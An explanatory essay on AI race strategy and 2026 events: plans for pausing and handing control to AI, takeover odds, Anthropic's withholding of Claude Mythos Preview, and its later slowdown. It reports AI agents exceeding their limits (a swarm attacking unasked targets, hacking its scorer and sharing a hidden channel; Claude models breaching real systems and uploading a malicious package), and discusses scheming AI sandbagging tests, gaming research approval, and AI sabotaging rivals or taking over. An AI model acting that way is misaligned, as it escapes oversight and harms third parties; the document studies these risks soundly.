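A company with an unusually large lead can pause before reaching the minimum level and still have enough time when it gets there. A company might also want to stop early if it could not control a smarter AI. Greenblatt and Larsen think the world would usually be safer if the company accepted some of that risk and kept going, because stopping early would leave less time to prepare the handoff. This recommendation is uncomfortable because the company would be continuing partly on the grounds that its rivals will.

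Going beyond the minimum level makes sense if safety research is advancing slowly because the AI isn't clever enough. Greenblatt and Larsen instead expect the research to be limited by how fast people can understand and check it, so a smarter AI wouldn't help much. They would also go further if they were confident that their methods prevented scheming at higher levels, or if the company needed more capable AI for a goal other than a handoff. In a Plan D company, the safety team may be unable to stop its colleagues from going further, and would then have to do its work on whatever AI they build.

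The advice changes again if a rival advances mainly by theft. Suppose China's companies would move at a quarter of the leader's speed without stolen models and algorithms, and the leader is one year of full-speed work away from the minimum level. If the leader races, China's companies follow close behind by stealing its work. If it slows to a quarter of its speed, it takes four years to reach that level, and China still doesn't overtake it. The leader loses almost nothing by slowing down, because most of its extra speed was also speeding up its rival.

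Greenblatt and Larsen say this requires that China's own research be slow and that the American companies coordinate, since otherwise another American company would take the lead.

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He has joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He argues that AI companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while AI was rapidly improving itself, and the companies would be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. A company with poor security therefore loses less by slowing down early and is less likely to be able to slow down late, which is a strong reason for it not to save its whole pause for the end.

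### How the race could end after a handoff

The roadmap describes four ways the AI in charge could prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence. The most attractive is to find an alignment method that keeps working as AI improves, and give it to everyone. This works if the method slows AI development only slightly. If the slowdown stays large, a rival that is racing hard won't use the method and may catch up with a leader that does.

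The AI could instead get ahead of all competitors, first in software and then in physical technology. It could support regulation that requires everyone to use the expensive method, or that bars other companies from building advanced AI. Or it could sabotage competitors, for example by hacking their projects, planting secret loyalties in their models or taking over the world on its developer's behalf.

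The last of these is effectively a pivotal act, except that the AI would do most of the planning. A rival that learned a handoff was approaching might act before it knew which of the four endings the AI preferred.

### Alternatives to a handoff

If alignment looks too hard, Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that a responsible leader might stop improving its AI and let a rival overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety research and share the results with whichever company eventually makes a handoff. Giving up the lead would also show governments and competitors that its warnings were sincere, because a company that only wanted publicity wouldn't do that. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* likewise lists self-destruction among the outcomes Magma might aim for, alongside a long coordinated pause and safely letting AI take over the work of making AI more capable.

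One objection is that a company that overtakes the careful developer may not use its research. Greenblatt and Larsen take this seriously but warn that a company would also like to believe it. They think letting a rival overtake may look, in hindsight, like the obviously moral choice. They compare it to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though someone less scrupulous would have taken the refuser's place. They also think a chief executive would be quite unlikely to agree.

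Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the stronger view that a careful company must stop whatever its rivals do. He would prefer a worldwide pause, but if the race continues, he wants the careful companies to be as far ahead as possible and to use that lead for alignment research, helped by AI that is close to superintelligence. He thinks people who care about AI safety have become too willing to give up this fallback for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

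Another option is to make people better able to manage AI, most plausibly by running copies of human brains on computers. The roadmap gives a very low-confidence guess that this would take three to five years, even with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars, so it is almost hopeless with a lead of a few months.

The company could also keep AI under human control and use it to gain a military advantage, which might allow years of safety research. A government is better placed to do this than a company, and this plan would frighten other governments at least as much as the handoff would.

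### The odds

Greenblatt and Larsen warn that misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, Plan C. The plan is meant to make the best use of too little time, and they don't expect real companies to behave even this sensibly.

Lifland has estimated how the plans in *AI 2040* compare. The letters mean slightly different things there. Plan B is now sabotage of China, and Plan C+ adds domestic regulation to the leader's own restraint. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the figures, which assume that each attempt begins in early 2029:

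| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leader spends some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
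| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The last column gives the range across five of the six *AI 2040* authors, and the other figures are Lifland's own. According to Hamamoto, Lifland is not at all confident in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He puts the chance of takeover under an international slowdown at 28 per cent, compared with Greenblatt's 7 per cent, though the two versions of Plan A are not identical.

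By these estimates, Plan C adds only about 0.1 years, or five weeks, to the period in which AI goes from automating coding to being able to take over, but it raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points. If Lifland is right, most of the benefit must come from how seriously the company works on safety and when it slows down, rather than from the total delay. A company could get some of that benefit even with a very short lead.

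The table can also help a company judge roughly whether to let a rival overtake it. If Plan C carries a 60 per cent risk of takeover and leaving the race to others carries 75 per cent, stopping is the better choice only if the company's exported research and its example would cut the 75 per cent risk by more than 15 points. Persuading governments to adopt Plan A would be enough, since the risk would then fall to 28 per cent, but it is hard to estimate how likely one company's sacrifice is to persuade them.

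### Can AI do the safety work?

The plan works only if the company avoids a catastrophe before the pause, gets honest work from its AI, finishes in time, recognises when the AI is ready and leaves it enough of the lead. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would have a 33 per cent chance. Some steps do back each other up. For example, good restraints can limit the harm if the company wrongly concludes that its AI isn't scheming.

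Relying on AI for safety research is the most worrying step. Even without deliberate sabotage, AI may learn to produce work that people approve of, which is easier than producing work that is right. Greenblatt and Larsen note that AI is already good at philosophy that sounds convincing but isn't valid. Current models are also better at coding and AI research than at safety research. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (November 2026) cites evidence that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If such weaknesses persist, the 25 months of research in the earlier example could be mostly plausible but worthless.

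Christiano still hopes this approach will work. In Patel's interview, he gives no single current method better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI will find a solution while it is rapidly improving. He also sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. If he is right, there may be no time for a plan that relies mainly on human researchers.

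Other people object to the goal of letting AI take charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls planning for this "handoverism". Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants humans to stay in control, with monitored and aligned AI kept far enough ahead of misaligned AI to contain it. But this would require a limit on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz agrees that most AI companies know people don't want a handoff, but thinks they have no better plan. He thinks every alternative to a handoff is worse, except not building superintelligence.

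### Would the company know when to stop?

There is no agreed test for the minimum level of AI capability needed for a handoff. Larsen, who is very uncertain, gives an 80 per cent range of 5 to 100 times for how much AI at that level would speed up AI research. The speedup depends on which skills develop first. If AI remains poor at the hardest conceptual work, it could make capabilities research extremely fast long before it is fit to manage anything.

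A short delay in evaluating a model matters more as research speeds up. If AI is making progress ten times as fast as before, a company that spends two weeks on an evaluation will make as much progress in that time as it used to make in 20 weeks, unless it stops all other development. A scheming AI would also have a reason to do badly on a test if a high score would trigger a pause.

Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated. This would at least help outsiders notice an unannounced handoff to AI, which Greenblatt and Larsen expect in practice. They predict that companies will increase capabilities too quickly but put off any formal handoff because they want people to stay involved. People will then become too slow to follow what the AI is doing, and will lose control without having decided to give it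 up. Greenblatt and Larsen would prefer the company to decide deliberately when to hand over control.

### Would executives stop?

The pause would begin just as AI became able to do the company's most valuable work by itself. For several months, an executive would have to keep the AI from improving its successors while knowing that a rival was approaching the same point. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that sincerely planned to slow down may no longer want to when the time comes.

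Scaling aggressively before the tripling threshold, as *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* recommends, adds to this problem. It gives the careful company a lead to spend later, but it also brings the dangerous period closer and gives rivals a reason to hurry. If the company then refuses to pause, its scaling will only have sped up the race. Anthropic's six-week training delay in 2026 suggests that a company near the front can slow down a little, but the pause in the example lasts more than three times as long.

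No American company had a six-month lead over the others in late 2026, so the example fits a group of companies better than a single one. Alexander suggests that careful companies in the lead could pause together until the nearest reckless developer catches up. A joint pause could use most of the American lead over China, but each executive would have to believe that the others had stopped.

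## Withholding a model and using it for defence: Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether to sell Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. This was an easier decision than whether to pause for five months. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It would first give selected organisations access, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. This is the clearest real example so far of defensive deployment, although the danger came mainly from people who might misuse the AI.

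*Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme of the same name, explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely. In the system card, its technical report on the model, Anthropic also attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. The company's formal safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

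### Who got the model

Anthropic named eleven partners: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

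Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations, whose software anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. About 96 per cent of the commitment was therefore for the use of Anthropic's own product. The model was most helpful for finding flaws, which turned out not to be the hard part.

### How much time the restriction bought

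Withholding the model did nothing to slow other developers. The time it bought would end when attackers could get a comparable model from someone else, or when Anthropic released one itself. Several events could mark that point:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro, about level with Claude Fable 5 in overall capability | 23 April | 16 days |
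| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards | Early June | About 9 weeks |
| Researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol report a critical flaw in PHP | 11 August | 18 weeks |
| OpenAI says its Astra model has reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity | 1 September | 21 weeks |
| The best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity | October | About 6 months |

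The April date is probably too early, because a similar overall score doesn't mean equal skill at hacking. In late May, Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) still described comparable models from other companies as coming soon.

Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5 was the best publicly available model when it came out. Its release ended the restriction only to the extent that attackers could get around its safeguards, and the US government worried that they could. Fluid Attacks, a security company, reports that access stopped after a government directive, which Anthropic said was about a narrow possible way around those safeguards. The government lifted its export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July.

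OpenAI had probably caught up with Mythos Preview by late summer. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Astra may have been well ahead of Mythos Preview by then, so OpenAI could have caught up before September. The PHP discovery in August also suggests this.

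An attacker who can download a model doesn't have to get past a company's safeguards. If the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading models in October, it was about as capable as the leading models of March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That estimate may not count models that companies had withheld, so open-weight models may have been further behind.

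The restriction therefore gave defenders at least nine weeks, and probably about four months, before a rival had a similar model, and perhaps six months or more before anyone could download one. Anthropic could have added up to six weeks by bringing in all its partners on 24 February, when it began using an early version internally.

These estimates assume that Mythos Preview was ahead. The security expert Bruce Schneier denied that it was better than other models at finding flaws in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Anthropic's May update cites evidence against this view. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's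 previous best model. The Mozilla comparison doesn't show how close OpenAI or Google was, but the institute's result is hard to reconcile with Schneier's view.

### The race between repair and spread

A flaw remains useful to attackers until somebody has found, confirmed, reported and patched it, and users have installed the patch. A head start helps defenders with a particular flaw only if all these steps are finished before attackers have a comparable model.

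Suppose *W* is 18 weeks. If a flaw takes four weeks to be confirmed, two weeks to be patched and ten weeks for users to install the patch, it is closed after 16 weeks. If confirmation takes seven weeks because the queue has grown, the total is 19 weeks, and the flaw is still open when attackers get the model. The two weeks for a patch is Anthropic's average for serious flaws, and the other numbers are invented. A better model finds more flaws faster, but this also lengthens the queues for confirming flaws, patching them and installing the patches.

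Publishing a patch starts another race, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Researchers showed how cheap this has become when they used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox patches into attacks. Users who install updates late can therefore be in more danger after a patch is published than before.

In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered cyberattacks on advanced systems could be months away, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. On 27 August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an open letter that said defenders had "a limited window". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets,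 and the launch partners in April had not included organisations of either kind.

### Why repairs lagged so far behind

Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Most of these were in the partners' own software, and the partners have published little about how many they have repaired. The best public record covers open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, preserved the figures from May, and Anthropic (2026) has published newer ones:

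| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The backlog of reported flaws tripled. At that rate of patching, clearing it would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

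The table makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports are false alarms or concern minor flaws. Fixing the few hundred most dangerous flaws in the most widely used programs could also be worth more than fixing thousands of others. But the table counts patches that maintainers have released, and users may not have installed them.

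The first bottleneck is checking the findings. Anthropic pays six outside security companies to confirm them, and by November the companies had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966. They judged 94 per cent of those to be real, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed findings on to maintainers. It sent another 3,225 without this check, sometimes because maintainers had asked for them.

Open-source maintainers are the next bottleneck. They were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster because they can approve their own changes, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw in open-source software has to persuade a maintainer to act. Anthropic's May update reports that businesses used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch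 over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck examined the programme almost five months after it began. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws he compared as high or critical, but maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent of them that highly. If a model exaggerates the danger, maintainers find it harder to decide what to fix first. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck's earlier analysis of the same records described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used security program, that the company AISLE had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic's report. Other defenders were evidently finding some of the same flaws without Mythos Preview, and attackers might have been too.

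Around the time OpenAI announced Astra's new threshold, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in open-source software. The patches were useful, but they fixed only a small part of what the model had found, and by then the head start was nearly over.

### When the secret gets out: PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs around 70 per cent of websites. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on it, had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026. Then, on 11 August, the security company Calif reported a flaw that could let an outsider take over a server. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), Calif was working with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day.

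PHP's developers had seen the first signs of the flaw two years before. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that they considered several repairs, but each had serious drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on one. Nobody had yet shown that attackers could use the flaw, so the work kept stalling. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The reports in August made the repair its top priority, and the finished patch changed about 200 files.

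The people involved kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks and planned to release the patches on 22 October. On 20 October, the official reference numbers of two critical flaws began to circulate online. Calif then mistakenly published a video of a working attack. The next morning, the software company Chainguard published files containing the fix, which the PHP Foundation considers a breach of the agreed secrecy, as Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. PHP's developers released the patches that day, one day early.

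*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attack to 17 October, three days before the reference numbers appeared, so the leak probably wasn't what enabled the first attacks. Somebody had either learned the secret earlier or found a flaw independently.

Users could install the patches only once they were public, when attackers could study them too. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP and where to get the update. A week later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network connected to the US government. In November, PHP's developers patched seven more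 critical flaws, and one of those patches completed an October repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

The damage could have been much worse, and in December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. But PHP had advantages that most open-source projects lack, including a foundation that could pay several people to work on the repair full time. A project with one volunteer would have needed longer than ten weeks or had to release a worse patch.

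The matching reports from Calif and OpenAI also affect how much a head start is worth. If people with similar AI tend to find the same flaws, each repair probably fixes one that attackers would have found, but defenders also can't expect to be the only ones who know about a flaw for long.

### Keeping a method secret: cryptography

In July Anthropic published new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. Researchers had found the attacks with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that Anthropic could describe them openly because they didn't affect any system in use.

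The next important discovery was more dangerous. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and exact discovery dates. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

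Secrecy makes more sense in this case than in the PHP case. New encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers already exist and use different mathematics. Users can switch to them without being told what is wrong with the old ones, and the switch doesn't reveal the weakness to attackers.

The difficulty is that the switch takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to be several years away and have now moved it to the first half of 2027. Even these two companies, which know exactly what the problem is, may need almost seven months. Both found weaknesses separately in recent months, so a third developer could do the same before most of the world has switched. The joint statement acknowledges that American labs are not the only ones doing such research, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't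 stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

A vague warning also causes harm. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Without clear information, people speculated that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a US official told people they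 did not have to hoard food.

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had added to the confusion by announcing a different result, a theoretical attack on the new standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical, and the NSA has announced no plan to abandon the standard it uses. Still, the people telling organisations to hurry towards the new standards wouldn't say what was wrong with the old ones, and AI had just found theoretical weaknesses in the new ones.

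### Who chooses, and who can check

Project Glasswing let Anthropic, a private company, decide whose software to protect first. Most of the launch partners were large American corporations, and some compete with each other or with companies that got no access. Anthropic could reply that the partners' software is so widely used that repairing it protects billions of other people. It suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. In October it moved the partners into a programme with three levels of access. Other security teams can apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

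Government involvement doesn't fully answer this objection. The US government showed in June that it could overrule Anthropic's choices about access, but other countries had no such power. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. A foreign government would have good reason to worry about what those officials might do with that knowledge, or with the models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, notes that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws it found instead of reporting them.

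Secrecy also makes the companies' claims hard to check. Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed list contained only 202. He suspected that the company had used AI to compile the records and hadn't reviewed them enough.

As a partial answer, Anthropic publishes a hash for many of its unpublished findings. A hash is a short code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that they haven't changed. A hash can't show that a flaw is real or serious, though, so until the details come out, outsiders still depend on the security companies that Anthropic hires.

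Some cryptographic results would be easier to verify. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that if an attack works completely and runs in a few hours, its discoverers can let others try it. A smaller improvement on existing attacks is harder to check, because experts have to confirm that a proof establishes the right thing. A company keeping a complete attack secret could still solve a challenge set by outsiders, which would show that the attack works without revealing how.

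Announcing Mythos Preview may also have shown rivals what to aim for, though this probably mattered less than it did for the atomic bomb. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skills to its general ability to write code and reason, which every leading developer was already trying to improve. The announcement more likely encouraged less advanced developers, who learned that a large jump was possible. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic had accidentally revealed the model's existence about two weeks earlier, so it didn't fully control the timing. The partners also couldn't have prepared without knowing what the model could do.

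Finally, withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell is good advertising. Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and partners that came to rely on the model would pay for it once their credits ran out. Withholding the model also kept rivals from training their own models on its answers. Mowshowitz defends the decision by contrasting it with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019, which rested on a general fear of what the model might do. Mythos Preview had already found specific flaws in software that almost everyone uses, so the danger was real even if Anthropic also benefited from the publicity.

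The restriction cost Anthropic some sales but didn't require it to slow its research. The company continued to use Mythos-class models internally and build new ones, so it kept most of its technical lead. Withholding a model is therefore one of the less demanding precautions a leading developer can take, but Anthropic didn't keep it up for long. On 22 May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. It released Claude Fable 5 less than three weeks later.

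## Anthropic's decision to slow down in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic went beyond withholding a model and began to slow its research. It postponed training its next generation of models, moved many of its capabilities researchers to safety work and let outside evaluators into the company. Its closest rival was at most weeks or months behind, so any delay could easily let that rival take the lead.

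### The race to the top

Anthropic sells some of the world's most capable AI while warning that such AI could cause a catastrophe. Amodei justifies this by what he calls the race to the top, the idea that a careful company can make the whole industry safer by competing in it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on how carefully companies build it. A careful company can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, attract people who want to work somewhere responsible, and give the public detailed analyses of the risks.

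Amodei's best example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every precaution slows a team down. The race to the top instead relies on precautions that bring the developer some benefit in return, so that rivals have a selfish reason to copy them. This is plausible for anything a job candidate can see, such as a published safety policy. It is less plausible for expensive work that nobody outside the company notices, and a rival may copy only the visible part.

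Amodei also admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company in the lead has more influence over others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing the two, though he believes its record supports the strategy overall.

### The promise to pause

A company that means to lead carefully also has to be willing to stop. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched each level of AI capability with a set of safeguards. If the safeguards fell behind, the company would pause the training of more powerful models. Every main version of the policy has included an exception for dangerous competition, but the exception has grown:

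| Version | When Anthropic should hold back | What could release it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Its safety procedures can't keep up with its models | An extreme emergency, in which a reckless developer is about to cause a catastrophe |
| October 2024 | A model reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready | A rival passes the threshold without similar safeguards, so Anthropic would add little to the risk |
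| February 2026 | It has a clear lead but no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It no longer has the lead |

The 2026 revision also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought every developer should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. The old promise was stricter, but the company might not have kept it. Karnofsky acknowledged that the old promise also pressured staff to conclude that a model was below the threshold.

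Under the new version, Anthropic has to hold back only while it is ahead, and with OpenAI so close behind, that condition might rarely be met. The revision also weakens the policy's effect on rivals. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly leads others to slow down too. A promise that lapses when a rival catches up gives that rival no reason to slow down, and may even encourage it to speed up.

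Amodei describes the delay he announced in November as a proactive choice, made because Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next models than it had at the time. The decision shows that the company can still hold back when the lead is small. But it can also change a standard it sets for itself, as it did in February.

### What changed in the summer

In 2023 Amodei saw little point in slowing down. He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches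 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment.

He published the essay on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which supported this.

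The other reason was that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to Amodei, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The agents also tried to hack the system that scored their work.

*The Pacing of the Frontier* adds that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face, so it couldn't have cut off the channel in time, the way OpenBrain cuts off Agent-4's shared memory in *AI 2027*.

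The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done far more harm. He fears that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The incident is weak evidence for that timeline, which depends on how fast capabilities grow, but it shows that a leading company can train misaligned agents for months without noticing.

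Amodei told every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and Anthropic's own models had also caused incidents. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. The testers had also deliberately switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

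Anthropic had started to slow down before Amodei's essay. By 1 September it had paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy. Some product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and built a system that stops a task and alerts a person if a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment.

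These repairs deal with a known fault. The steps Amodei announced in September and November are more ambitious, because they are supposed to give safety work time to catch up with capabilities before the next fault appears.

### Letting evaluators in

In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to what employees have. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the organisations now working inside Anthropic are METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They are supposed to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

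Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators inside the company make it harder for Anthropic to leave out embarrassing facts. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, found that the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

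The evaluators can't order the company to stop. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the government requires banks to have supervisors, whose findings can lead to heavy fines. He thinks the evaluators more closely resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, he expects many of them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent and has only as much authority as Anthropic allows it.

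METR's unpaid assessment in October partly answers this objection, but the heavy redactions show how much control Anthropic kept. The arrangement is much better than giving outsiders no access, but it depends on Anthropic's continuing consent. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it. The other steps Anthropic announced also depend on outside access, because the public has no other independent way to check most of them.

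### Holding back releases

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. These are separate systems that screen users' requests and the model's outputs, for instance to block help with a cyberattack. Amodei writes that the classifiers were not good enough for more capable models and that this delayed some launches.

This step protects the public from people who would misuse a model, but it does nothing about a misaligned model that the company is already using internally. Anthropic addressed part of that problem separately by delaying the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limiting the model's use while the company continued testing and improved its monitoring.

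The pause is hard to detect from release dates because outsiders don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have released a model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 had also come out on 9 November, only three weeks before Amodei's second essay. Anthropic also makes the decision to resume. Outside researchers can help check that decision by trying to get around the improved classifiers once they are in use.

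### Moving people to safety work

Over several months, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from its core capabilities teams to alignment and security. In November it began to move more than 100 others. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that they came from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and inference (running models efficiently). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included several of the company's most senior capabilities leads.

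This may be the most valuable step after the evaluators, because it moves people from one kind of work to the other. Senior researchers who know how Anthropic trains its models are well placed to find where that training goes wrong. If they have to give up projects they know well, the company can't easily reverse the decision in a week.

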